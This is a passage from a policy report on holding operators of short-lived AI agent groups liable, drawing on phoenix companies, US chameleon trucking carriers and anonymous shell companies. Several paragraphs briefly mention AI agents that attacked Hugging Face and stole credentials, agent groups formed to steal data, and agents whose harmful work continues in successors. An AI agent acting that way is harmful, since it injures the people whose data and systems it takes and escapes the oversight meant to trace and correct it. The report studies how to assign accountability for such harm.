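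The audit office concluded that the taskforce was making progress but that nobody could yet tell whether it had substantially reduced phoenix activity. By November 2018, the taskforce had completed only one of its joint operations against the worst offenders. The tax office's evaluation, covering 2014 to 2017, used 24 performance indicators, of which eight were met, six were missed and another eight had no data. The audit is now seven years old, and the later totals do not show whether the taskforce has substantially reduced phoenix activity, because they measure money collected rather than schemes prevented.

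### Making directors pay

The Australian tax office can use a director penalty notice to recover a company's unpaid tax from its directors. The Tax Ombudsman's *Terms of reference* for a review of these notices explains that directors become personally liable when their company fails to pay GST, income tax withheld from wages, or the charge for unpaid pension contributions on time. Directors who have since resigned are still liable for the period in which they held the post. A director who reports the debt late may have far fewer ways of resolving it, which reduces the advantage of keeping quiet.

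The notice lets the tax office collect from the director's own savings too. The office has to show only that the company owed the tax and that the person was a director at the time, although the law allows some defences. It does not have to show that the director planned to escape the debt.

In 2024–25 the tax office issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices to directors of about 64,000 companies, according to the Tax Ombudsman's *ATO’s administration of Director Penalty Notices*. Most of those companies were presumably only late with their taxes. A later audit by the Australian National Audit Office reports that the tax office had eased debt collection during the pandemic, resumed firmer action in 2023–24, and faced A$54.2 billion in collectable debt by 2024–25. The Ombudsman reports that notices rose 136 per cent in a year. *A resourcing shift in the ATO?* (Butler, O’Connell and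 Gamble, 2025) gives a lower count for the previous year, which would make the rise about 215 per cent. It also reports that directors have received notices in error, perhaps because the office has automated more of its debt collection.

A rule that makes people liable solely because they were directors will sometimes penalise the wrong person. The Ombudsman's review, due in April 2027, is examining how the tax office treats people who were coerced into a directorship or did not know they were directors. A student who signed a form as a favour to an employer could owe the tax on a business the student never ran. Former directors also have trouble defending themselves, because the tax office no longer treats them as authorised to receive the company's information.

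Even when the right person is held liable, that person may be unable to pay. In the Australian Taxation Office's *Phoenix activity case studies*, a property developer liquidated companies six times in five years and left more than A$160 million in unpaid debts. A court ordered the developer to pay A$9.4 million, about 6 per cent of those debts, and the developer went bankrupt. Personal liability had raised the assets available for compensation from almost nothing to whatever the developer owned, which was still small compared with the harm.

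### Reversing the sale

Director penalties leave the business with the new company. Jones Day's *Stopping the Phoenix From Rising* (2022) describes a February 2020 change to the law that lets a court cancel the transfer of the business. The change covers "creditor-defeating dispositions", which are transfers that keep property from creditors and are made for less than both the market value and the best price reasonably obtainable.

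The first case, *Re Intellicomms*, reached the Supreme Court of Victoria in 2022. According to Conventus Law, the company sold its business for about A$20,000 minutes before it resolved to go into liquidation. The sole director's sister controlled the buyer, and a creditor had been willing to pay much more. The judge saw "all the hallmarks of a classic phoenix transaction" and set the sale aside.

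The ruling made later claims easier to prove. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Court declares a clear creditor-defeating disposition under new anti-phoenixing legislation* explains that liquidators need only show that the price was probably below both measures, without establishing exactly what the business was worth. This helps liquidators because people who plan to empty a company rarely leave good accounts behind.

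However, Ball and Hanrahan (2022) point out in *Unravelling phoenix transactions* that this remedy let the liquidators recover only the property in the sale, not what the new company had acquired afterwards. The longer a phoenix company trades before anyone challenges it, the more of its value will be unrecoverable.

### Customers, advisers and identity numbers

A business that intends to keep operating needs customers, and the money they owe it is an asset that the owner cannot easily hide. The tax office can issue a garnishee notice, which orders a customer to pay the office instead of the company. In one of the tax office's case studies, several agencies simultaneously sent such notices to the customers of a road transport operator with a long history of phoenixing. The operator agreed to a payment plan with each agency and has paid more than A$1 million. The operator's main fuel supplier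 also tightened its credit terms, so it would lose less money if the operator phoenixed again.

The tax office has two other powers over companies that hide what they owe. It can estimate a debt when a company files no return, and it can withhold refunds until the company files the missing paperwork. These powers reduce what a company gains by keeping no records.

The authorities have also pursued the professionals who make phoenix schemes possible. A liquidator is supposed to investigate a failed company on behalf of its creditors, so a careless one can miss a sale of assets for less than they were worth. The tax office took a Sydney liquidator to the Federal Court, which found systemic negligence across more than 23 companies and disqualified him for ten years. Such professionals are easier to deter than phoenix operators because they risk losing the licence they need to work.

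Since November 2021, new directors have had to verify their identity with the government and obtain a director identity number, which they keep across all their companies. This makes it harder to use invented directors and lets investigators list every company a person has run. Identity checks alone could not have exposed the stand-in directors in the labour-hire case, because they were real students and employees. Investigators could use the numbers to see that the same acquaintances kept appearing as directors, but the men who withdrew the cash would not be in the records if they held no directorship.

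### Britain's experience

Britain has comparable powers but has used them less. Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 bars directors of a company that went into insolvent liquidation from running another business under the same or a similar name for five years, with some exceptions. Anyone who breaks the rule becomes personally liable for the new business's debts, but an owner can comply by choosing a different name.

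Since 2020, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has also been able to issue notices that make directors liable for tax their companies escaped through contrived insolvency. The notices can also cover "other persons connected to those companies", and liability is joint and several, according to the official description in Tax Research UK's *Progress on the abuse of limited companies for tax evasion* (2019). HMRC could therefore recover the whole debt from an organiser who hides behind a stand-in. The National Audit Office's *Tackling tax evasion in high street and online retail* (2024) found that HMRC had published only partial results of its phoenix work and had not clearly reported its effect.

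HMRC first estimated that it lost £570 million in tax to phoenix companies in 2022–23. City AM reports that HMRC later raised this to £836 million, about a fifth of the tax debts it failed to collect that year. The Insolvency Service, which seeks bans on unfit directors, disqualified 6,274 people from 2018–19 to 2023–24. Ross Martin's *NAO*, a summary of the audit, notes that only seven of those cases were for phoenixing. Some phoenix operators may be counted under other headings, such as failure to pay tax. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee still concluded that the service disqualifies "too few directors given the scale of corporate abuse" (quoted in Tax Research UK, 2025).

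A case from London shows how an investigation can fail without any clever concealment. From 2011 HMRC received detailed warnings that souvenir shops were closing companies before the companies filed accounts. Its teams for small and medium-sized businesses opened 44 enquiries over a decade. By March 2020 nine of these had brought in a total of £356,877, and nobody had been prosecuted. The teams dropped cases when a company appeared insolvent, even where a little more work would have shown that a new company was carrying on the same trade.

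Bans are also slow, and some directors ignore them. In 2024–25, a voluntary ban took an average of 22 months from the date of insolvency, and a court-ordered ban took 37. The Insolvency Service's *Landscaping boss ignored director ban and racked up £300,000 in unpaid tax* describes a man who was banned in 2019, ran a phoenix company anyway and again failed to pay HMRC. Stand-in directors are cheap. Credit Connect's *Four companies linked to scheme which risked undermining insolvency legislation* reports that one man, now banned for nine years, received more than £250,000 to become sole director of more than 400 companies, or roughly £600 for each.

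Deposits have a better record. HMRC can require a successor company to put up security against its future taxes, and in a 2020 project it used this power to protect £31 million in 103 cases, about £300,000 per case. The deposit resembles the minimum asset requirement that Shavell considered, but it applies only to businesses with a worrying history, so it keeps out fewer honest ones. The UK government's March 2025 plans rely on more of these deposits and more personal liability. PKF Francis Clark (2025) reports a target of doubling the tax protected, from £125 million to £250 million.

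More staff and powers may follow. In November 2025 the UK government announced £25 million over five years, which will pay for a taskforce of 50 people, according to Credit Connect's *Insolvency Service to receive additional funding to tackle rogue directors* (2025). That averages £5 million a year, compared with an estimated annual loss of £836 million. In March 2026 the government proposed letting courts ban a director after a single conviction for ignoring a demand for a deposit, and making undervalue sales to connected people easier to reverse. The Insolvency Service is to develop detailed plans after the consultation.

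HMRC's largest gain against elusive businesses came from a law that, from January 2021, made online marketplaces liable for the VAT on overseas firms' sales. Many of these firms had sold goods online without paying the tax, and 16 projects aimed at online retailers had raised £87 million. HMRC estimates that it now collects at least £1.5 billion more each year. This was five times its forecast, mainly, it says, because online shopping grew. Some sellers have since tried to escape the rule by posing as British firms. But HMRC no longer has to find thousands of sellers one at a time, because the marketplace handles the sales, has assets and wants to stay in business.

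### Who would take the director's place

These figures do not show how much personal liability contributed, because the agencies used several tools at once. The individual cases are more informative. Recovery improved when the agency had a claim against a person who was still there after the company was gone. The Australian tax office recovered money from the transport operator because he had a business to protect and faced personal liability for further misconduct. Organisers of another labour-hire syndicate agreed to repay old debts and began paying their workers' pension contributions. HMRC collected little from the souvenir shops while it stopped pursuing each debt once the company was insolvent.

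For a short-lived agent group, the nearest equivalent to a director is the operator, who still exists after the agents stop. A law modelled on director penalties could make operators liable for harm simply because they ran the agents. This would avoid the dispute over intent that makes a hacking claim over the Hugging Face attack so uncertain. Operators could still use stand-ins, as some directors do, by running agents through an account in an acquaintance's name. They would also be harder to identify than Australian directors, who are listed, because many agents have no registered operator.

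Unlike most victims, the tax office also usually knows how much a company should have paid, and it can estimate the sum if the company files nothing. Someone harmed by agents has to prove both the loss and who caused it. Legislators could borrow the idea behind these estimates by letting a court assume the facts least favourable to an operator who kept no logs, though this might also punish a careless operator whose agents did nothing wrong.

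Remedies that recover assets would work less well against groups of AI agents. Cancelling a sale helps creditors because it returns what the old company gave up, but an operator can copy an agent's specification without removing the original. Garnishee notices, which collect a debt from third parties who owe the debtor money, would work only against operators with paying customers, and not against a group that exists for two days to steal data.

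If the operator cannot be found or has no money, the developer is the other party likely to outlast the group. Like the online marketplaces, a large developer has assets and a business to protect. The marketplaces, however, could add the tax to each sale as it went through. A developer can watch for harmful behaviour when agents use its model through its own servers, but it may know nothing about a group that runs on someone else's.

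## American trucking companies that reopen under a new name

Some American trucking and bus companies escape their safety records much as phoenix companies escape their debts. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates carriers that work across state lines, records each one's inspections, violations and crashes under a registration number. A firm that FMCSA has fined or shut down can apply for a new number, often with the same vehicles and drivers, and start with an empty record. Firms that do this are known as chameleon carriers.

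FMCSA tries to recognise a returning firm when it applies and attach the old record to it, whereas the Australian tax office mostly pursued money that companies already owed. FMCSA therefore has to decide which shared details show that a new firm is really an old one, and how many honest newcomers it is willing to wrongly suspect.

### The crash at Sherman

On the evening of 7 August 2008, 55 passengers left a Vietnamese Catholic church in Houston on a chartered bus to a festival in Missouri. At about 12:45 the next morning, the bus crashed at a bridge in Sherman, Texas, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Motorcoach Run-Off-The-Bridge and Rollover*. Seventeen passengers died. The immediate cause was a punctured tyre, but NBC DFW's *Tire Puncture Caused Deadly Bus Crash* reports that investigators also found a series of official missteps that had allowed the bus on the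 road.

The operator, Iguala BusMex, had no insurance and no licence for the trip. According to Insurance Journal (2008), it listed the same owner and address as Angel Tours, a bus company that FMCSA had ordered out of service on 23 June, less than seven weeks before the crash. Iguala BusMex's application to FMCSA was still pending. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that before the crash FMCSA had no dedicated process for spotting such applications. A closed company could have applied online with the name, address, telephone number and officers already on file, and FMCSA would have approved the application.

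After the crash, FMCSA ordered both companies to stop operating. METRO Magazine's *Texas operator ordered to stop doing business* (2008) reports that FMCSA also addressed the order to each officer and director, which makes it harder for them to escape the order by registering a third company. Better screening of applications would not by itself have kept the bus off the road, because Iguala BusMex was carrying passengers without waiting for FMCSA to answer its application. The NTSB concluded that screening new companies would not work until FMCSA consistently enforced its orders to stop operating.

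### How GAO matched new firms to old ones

Immediately after the crash, FMCSA began vetting every application from for-hire bus companies, and it added household movers in April 2009. A computer compared each application with the records of poorly performing carriers. Specialists then searched for the company online and consulted local officials. By May 2011 they had vetted 5,777 applicants. They approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, some for reasons unrelated to a hidden past, and another 594 withdrew. The remaining 527 were movers that switched their applications to freight, which FMCSA did not vet. Officials suspected that some did so to avoid the check.

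Bus companies and movers made up only 2 per cent of new applicants in 2010, so GAO tested whether a computer could pick out suspicious firms of every kind. The test flagged a new applicant if its details closely matched those of an earlier carrier that had a motive to hide its past. The motive could be a bankruptcy, a crash that killed or injured someone, a fine, an order to stop operating or a failing safety rating.

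| Year | New applicants | Flagged by GAO | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49,232 | 759 | 1.5% |
| 2006 | 50,170 | 877 | 1.7% |
| 2007 | 54,581 | 895 | 1.6% |
| 2008 | 51,219 | 965 | 1.9% |
| 2009 | 55,404 | 1,008 | 1.8% |
| 2010 | 65,631 | 1,136 | 1.7% |

The number of flagged firms rose by half over the period, but applications also rose by a third, so the share of applicants flagged changed little. About 94 per cent of the flagged firms were freight carriers.

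To measure how closely two carriers matched, GAO used a points formula:

match score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × (social security number) + 2 × (employer tax number) + 2 × (Dun & Bradstreet number) + phone + 0.5 × (address)

Each term is 1 if the two carriers share that detail and 0 if they do not. A Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location. Because the formula multiplies the terms for company name and officer name, a shared company name adds nothing to the score unless an officer's name also matches. GAO set the threshold at 1.5, so a shared address alone, which scores 0.5, falls short. One applicant in 2009 scored 2 because it had the same company name, officer and phone number as a carrier that had crashed and been ordered off the road.

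The weights reflect officials' experience and how common each match was, since a detail shared by millions of pairs of carriers is weak evidence that the two carriers in any pair are the same business. More than 10 million pairs shared an address, about 3.1 million shared a company name and 251,000 shared an officer's name. Only 909 pairs shared a Dun & Bradstreet number, 231 an employer tax number and 201 a social security number.

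By the end of 2010, 18 per cent of the firms flagged over the six years (996 of 5,640) had gone on to have a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of the other newcomers (18,838 of 320,597). Crashes involving flagged firms killed 217 people and injured 3,561. Yet FMCSA had ordered only 7 per cent of the flagged firms out of service for safety violations, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

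Some of the difference in crashes may come from how much the firms drove. GAO did not exclude applicants that never operated, which could not have had crashes. A firm that continues an existing business is more likely to have run trucks from its first day. The comparison supports investigating flagged firms first, but it does not show that they were three times as dangerous per mile.

### Why an accurate test still accuses honest firms

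Owners also start new companies for legitimate reasons, such as a divorce, a death in the family or a move to another state. Unrelated firms sometimes choose the same name, and a new company may buy its trucks from a carrier with a bad record. GAO did not investigate the firms it flagged, so it could not say how many were chameleon carriers.

It did check whether the matches were all innocent, by comparing earlier carriers that had a motive to hide with those that did not. In 2009, 0.58 per cent of carriers with a motive matched a newcomer, compared with 0.23 per cent of those without. If all the matches were innocent, the first rate should have been no higher than the second.

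These rates also allow a rough estimate of how many matches were innocent. Of the earlier carriers with a motive, 1,198 matched a newcomer in 2009. At the lower rate, about 470 would have matched anyway, which suggests that around 39 per cent of the matches were innocent. The same calculation for 2010 gives 46 per cent. Both estimates assume that honest restarts are equally common in the two groups. The true share is higher if bankrupt owners often start again honestly, and lower if some carriers without a recorded motive were hiding something.

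Even a much better test would wrongly flag many honest firms, because honest applicants greatly outnumber chameleons. If 100,000 firms apply and 1,000 are chameleons, a test that catches 90 per cent of chameleons finds 900. If it also flags only 2 per cent of the 99,000 honest firms, that adds 1,980, so 69 per cent of the 2,880 flagged firms are honest. If it flagged only 1 per cent of honest firms, 990 of the 1,890 flagged firms, or slightly more than half, would still be honest.

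A match therefore justifies investigating a firm but is not enough to refuse it. GAO calculated that FMCSA could vet the flagged freight carriers, about 74 a month, by adding two or three specialists to its team of six. FMCSA thought it would need more. The extra checks would also delay honest applicants. Vetting took between a few weeks and more than two months, and a carrier for hire could not lawfully start work until it was finished.

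FMCSA also pointed out that the motive condition would miss the most skilful chameleons, which change identity before anyone has documented a violation.

### Merging the old record with the new one

An applicant has to satisfy FMCSA that it is fit, but once a firm has permission to operate, FMCSA has to prove that the firm is a chameleon, which puts the agency in a much weaker position. Until 2012 FMCSA relied largely on state rules about successor liability, under which a debt passes to whoever carries on the business that incurred it. These rules varied widely. In Florida the same officers, directors and shareholders had to be involved in both companies, so an owner could defeat a claim by naming a spouse as the new company's officer. In New York a case became difficult if the two companies had ever operated at the same time. In Texas the new company owed the old one's debts only if it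 had clearly agreed to take them on.

A 2010 ruling left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, so FMCSA gathered evidence for both. Its southern office told GAO that cases now took six to twelve months instead of three to six weeks. A first fine for evading the regulations was only $200 to $500, while an application for operating authority cost $300. But raising fines also gives a carrier more to gain from abandoning its name.

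FMCSA then issued a single national rule, in force from 29 May 2012. *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (FMCSA, 2013) explains that the rule lets the agency merge the records of carriers that change identity to avoid compliance. The agency can also shut down a firm that continues the business of one already ordered to stop operating. When FMCSA proves the link, the new firm can inherit the old one's unpaid fines and safety history, so the owner gains much less by changing the name.

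What counts as continuity? The U.S. House of Representatives' *Safety and Accountability in Freight Enforcement Act* (2026), a bill known as the SAFE Act, lists 14 factors for a new screening tool to examine. They include:

- common owners, officers and managers
- the same addresses, phone numbers or email addresses
- the same vehicles, drivers and facilities
- continuous insurance policies
- the price paid for any assets that changed hands
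- the dates on which one company closed and the other opened
- a similar name, similar advertising and a similar type of business.

The list does not include customers, though a firm that does the same work in the same area often keeps them. An owner can change a company's name for an application fee, but replacing the trucks and drivers costs far more and would mean giving up much of the business the owner was trying to save.

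If two firms' records were merged by mistake, an honest firm would have another company's crashes on its record and would probably pay higher insurance premiums. The SAFE Act would leave the final decision on each application to FMCSA's staff. A firm refused because of a flag would be told which factors had counted against it and would have 30 days to correct its application. FMCSA would then have another 30 days to decide again. An honest applicant could lose two months of work even if FMCSA approved the corrected application.

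### Screening and legislation up to 2026

FMCSA built a prototype screening tool in March 2013 using GAO's formula. In many cases the tool could not use one of the strongest pieces of evidence, the Dun & Bradstreet number, because new applicants often do not have one yet. After loading 3,742 recent applications, FMCSA judged the tool generally successful and planned to measure how often it was wrong. In February 2016 the agency extended vetting to all new applicants. GAO counted its recommendations as implemented, but its follow-up does not report how many honest firms were wrongly flagged or how many crashes were prevented.

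The practice has continued. Garner-Bunch (2026) writes in *Catching chameleons* that the industry has struggled for years to catch the craftiest of these carriers. On 3 February 2026 a truck hit a van in Indiana and killed four people. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*, citing news reports, links the truck to a network of carriers that used several identities and had 1,552 violations and 91 crashes between them. The figures come from a politician promoting a bill, but they show why merging the carriers' records matters, because an inspector who looked up only one carrier would have seen only part of that history.

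Congresswoman Harriet Hageman introduced the SAFE Act nine days after the crash. It would require a new estimate of how many chameleon carriers are on the road, an automated tool to detect their applications, and an audit to count the tool's errors. A May amendment added the measure to a House highway bill, which in June still had to pass both chambers, according to Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026). Two senators introduced a companion bill on 28 July. The original House bill was then still in a subcommittee, with 19 co-sponsors, according to TTNews' *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers*.

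Other proposals apply after a carrier has registered. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately. This would protect the public sooner, but a firm flagged by mistake would have to stop work at once. A separate freight-fraud bill, covered in Overdrive's *More teeth in freight fraud enforcement*, would require carriers to report a change of owner within 30 days.

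These measures depend on accurate registration data, and FMCSA is still moving to a new registration system, Motus. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that in September FMCSA stopped enforcing the two-yearly updates due from 1 June while it stabilised the system. The agency also warned carriers about fake websites imitating Motus. Until the updates resume, some of the addresses and phone numbers used for matching will be out of date. In November FMCSA's complaint centre began accepting complaints about registration fraud, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA enhances complaint center to improve safety reporting* (2026).

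### Recognising an AI agent that has come back

FMCSA can compare carriers because the law requires them to submit their details before they operate. Few AI agents register with anyone, although some proposals would give them lasting identifiers. For now, an investigator would have to collect comparable details from the companies whose services an agent had used.

The AI model is the easiest of these details to establish and among the least useful. A few developers supply most of the leading models, and thousands of unconnected customers run agents on the same one. If 10,000 unrelated agents share a model, they form about 50 million matching pairs, five times as many as the carriers that shared an address. An operator can also switch easily to another developer's model. A long set of private instructions is rarer and so better evidence, but an operator can have a model reword it in minutes,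 and strangers often copy published instructions.

An access key is a secret code that lets a program use an online service. Two agents that use the same key probably belong to the same account holder, unless one of them stole it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, stole credentials. Agents with different keys may still belong to the same operator, who can usually create a new key in seconds.

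A payment account is harder to replace if the provider checks its customers' identities. But a company may pay for hundreds of unrelated agents from one account, so a shared account suggests that two agents have the same operator but doesn't show that one continues the other.

An agent's stored memory is the nearest equivalent to a carrier's trucks. It may hold the contacts, stolen data or half-finished work that made the old agent useful, and an operator who discarded it would have to start again. An investigator who found the same work in two agents, as after the handover between OpenAI's agents, would have good reason to connect them. But memory, unlike a truck, can be copied, so several new agents could each hold all of it, and one of them might belong to a stranger who had bought it.

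The operator matters most for compensation. An operator gives up control of its agents if it hands them to a genuinely different operator. But it can keep control if the account is held by a stand-in, like the spouse who becomes an officer of a trucking company in Florida.

False matches would be a larger problem for AI agents than for trucking companies because there are so many more agents. Suppose a million new agents start in a month and 100 of them are successors to agents that caused harm. A test that caught 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged one honest agent in a thousand would flag about 1,000 honest agents, so about 92 per cent of its flags would be wrong. GAO reduced this problem by flagging only new carriers that matched a carrier with a bad record. A short-lived agent group may finish before anyone records a violation, which would leave no bad record to match.

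Merging records would also be harder for agent groups than for trucking companies. A chameleon carrier is usually one company replacing another, so FMCSA knows which company should inherit the old record. But each member of an agent group could join a different new group and bring a copy of the shared memory. The trucking cases don't show whether every new group should inherit the whole record, or only those whose former member took part in the harm.

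## Shell companies and the search for their owners

FMCSA's method of matching trucking companies is much less useful when the name on file belongs to another company or a stand-in. A shell company has no real business of its own, and people often use one to hold assets or hide who owns them. Investigators want to find its beneficial owner, the human being who actually owns or controls it.

Most shell companies are lawful, but *Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes some exceptions. In December 2009, a search of a plane in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company. A 2014 blog post by Sharman, also titled *Global Shell Games*, cites a review of 213 cases of grand corruption. In 150 of them, the culprits had used shell companies or, more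 rarely, trusts to launder a total of $56.4 billion.

### How three companies hide one person

Suppose a fraudster sells fake investments through company A. Company B owns A, company C owns B, and the fraudster owns C. An American investigator starts with only A's name. The times in the table are assumptions.

| Company | What its register lists | Who knows the next name | How the investigator asks | Assumed time |
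|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in an American state | The address of the agent that formed it | That agent | Subpoena | 1 month |
| B, in a second country | Two directors who work for B's agent | B's agent | Request to the second country's government | 8 months |
| C, in a third country | A stand-in shareholder | C's agent, which may have a copy of the fraudster's passport | Request to the third country's government | 8 months |

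The investigator has to send these requests one at a time, because only B's agent can reveal that C exists. The search therefore takes 17 months if every request succeeds. A fourth company would add perhaps another eight months, and the fraudster could set it up in hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

The search fails completely if one agent in the chain never asked who its customer was. In an earlier test, a provider told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

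These formation agents are firms that file the paperwork for a new company and pay the fee. Many also supply an address and stand-in directors. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering, to which more than 180 countries have committed. It expects governments to be able to find any company's beneficial owner quickly. Findley and colleagues argued in 2012 that only formation agents could make this possible. They reasoned that police powers stop at the border, and they knew of only one company register, Jersey's, that recorded beneficial owners.

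A formation agent is a gatekeeper, a firm whose service an organisation needs in order to operate and which can be made to check its customers. The question is whether formation agents do check them.

### Thousands of emails from customers who did not exist

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. Each consultant said they wanted a company in order to reduce tax, limit liability and keep business confidential, and asked which identity documents the agent needed. The researchers disguised where the emails came from, pressed agents who did not answer the question about documents, and never bought a company.

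Agents received randomly assigned versions of the email, so differences in their answers can be attributed to the wording. In the ordinary version, the customer came from a small rich country such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the customer came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, the customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which was meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, threatened penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

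An agent complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of the agents that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for one, including 22 per cent that asked for no documents. The table shows how the answers varied, as a share of all emails sent. Agents in the United States received some different versions of the email, so the researchers analysed most of them separately.

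| Version of the email | International: no documents required | International: no reply | United States: no documents required | United States: no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 9.0% | 48.6% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 49.6% | – | – |
| Says the US tax authority enforces the rule | – | – | 7.6% | 79.9% |
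| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 49.9% | – | – |
| Suggests corruption | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |

Telling agents about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the reason they broke it. Threatening them with FATF penalties also had little effect. American agents were less likely to offer an untraceable company when the email said that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax authority, enforced the rule. Sharman notes that this claim was false. The IRS threat may have worked better because American agents file tax returns every year but presumably have no direct contact with FATF.

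Agents showed much of their extra caution by not replying. Those that did reply were only slightly more likely to ask for documents. In the international sample, 13 per cent of the agents that answered the terrorism email asked for none, compared with 16 per cent for the ordinary email. Among the American agents that replied, 38 per cent asked for none when the email mentioned the IRS, compared with 43 per cent for the ordinary email.

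The researchers later sent the agents that had never replied a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so their earlier silence does not mean that they were usually screening out suspicious customers.

The hint of corruption also made agents less likely to reply, but those that did were about as strict as before, with roughly a third asking for certified documents in both cases. The offer of extra money had a more worrying effect, cutting the share of all emails that led to a request for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. The share that led to an offer of a company with no documents also fell, though that change may have been chance. The evidence suggests that the money led agents to loosen their checks more readily than to drop them.

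### Stricter agents in the tax havens

Findley and colleagues turned these rates into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an untraceable company. It is 1 divided by the share of emails that produced such an offer. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A later paper by the team puts the rich countries at about 10, still the lowest of the three.

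Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an untraceable company. Only agents in Kenya did worse than the specialist incorporation firms in the United States. In the American sample, emails to 1,722 agents led to just 10 requests for certified documents. A radio reporter found the same contrast in 2012, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*. The reporter set up one company in Belize, where the agent followed the identity rule, and another in Delaware, where the agent asked nothing.

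Tax havens were stricter, perhaps because rich countries had pressed them hard to reform and because many of them regulate the agents that set up companies, which the United States did not. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit these agents. An agent that could have its files inspected and lose its licence has a reason to ask for a passport. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest, because the researchers could assign emails at random but not national laws. Tax havens differ from other countries in many ways, including how much they depend on the trade in companies.

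A country's written laws were a poor guide to how its company-formation agents behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared agents' behaviour with the grades that FATF gives countries after reviewing their laws. The grade for the rule on beneficial owners explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in compliance, and the grades for two related rules explained almost none. Agents in tax havens reacted markedly when an email mentioned international law, while agents elsewhere largely ignored it. This may be because agents in tax havens are more likely to expect an audit.

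Even the strict countries offer limited protection against a patient fraudster, who can keep writing to company-formation agents until a careless one replies. If 4 per cent of emails to tax havens produce an offer of an untraceable company, and each answer is independent of the others, 30 emails have about a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one such offer. At the international average of 8.4 per cent, the chance is about 93 per cent.

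### The repeat ten years later

The team ran the experiment again in 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened their rules over the previous decade. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of emails producing an offer that required no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. Full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent, so some agents may have become more careful about whom they served.

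The two groups of agents differed because the researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and some firms had closed since the first round, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files were leaked as the Panama Papers. The researchers therefore treat the decline as tentative. Even so, these figures show little sign that the new rules had made untraceable companies scarcer.

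Banks might have caught what the agents missed, because a shell company usually needs an account before it can move money. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. They were also insensitive to how much money the customer offered, which is hard to explain if they were knowingly trading risk for profit. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines. A gatekeeper with a great deal to lose can therefore still fail if its staff are used to collecting forms and nobody tests whether the forms stop anyone.

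### Britain's register before and after identity checks

A government can also collect owners' names itself. Britain has required companies to declare their beneficial owners on a public register since 2016, but for years nobody verified the entries. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. An ordinary name borrowed from a stranger is much harder to spot than these, and more useful to a criminal.

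Since 18 November 2025, directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity through a government website or an authorised agent. Existing companies had a year to comply. Progress was slow at first, especially among beneficial owners, who mattered most. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) cites official figures showing that 55 per cent of directors but only 42 per cent of beneficial owners had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June 2026.

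Most companies had complied with the identity checks by the end of the first year. Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1 per cent met the requirements on 11 November. Another 11.4 per cent, more than half a million of the about five million companies on the register, were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that the checks led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners. Companies House, which runs the register, has not yet shown whether the checks have made fraud rarer or investigations faster.

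The penalties so far are small. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes its first convictions, in September 2026, of two directors who had not verified their identities and a third who had let one of them carry on. The court fined them between £80 and £307, plus costs and a surcharge. Fines this small would hardly have deterred the man paid to be the director of more than 400 British companies. Companies House can also refer people for disqualification, which would be a heavier penalty for someone who is paid to act as a director.

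Identity checks confirm that the person on the register exists and agreed to be listed, but they cannot show whether that person controls the company, and neither can Australia's director identity numbers.

The rules also leave a gap at the start of a company's life. Directors must verify their identities before the company can form, but its beneficial owner has 14 days afterwards to do so. The delay hardly matters for a company that trades for years, but a short-lived group of agents could do all its damage in those two weeks.

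### The American register that lost its companies

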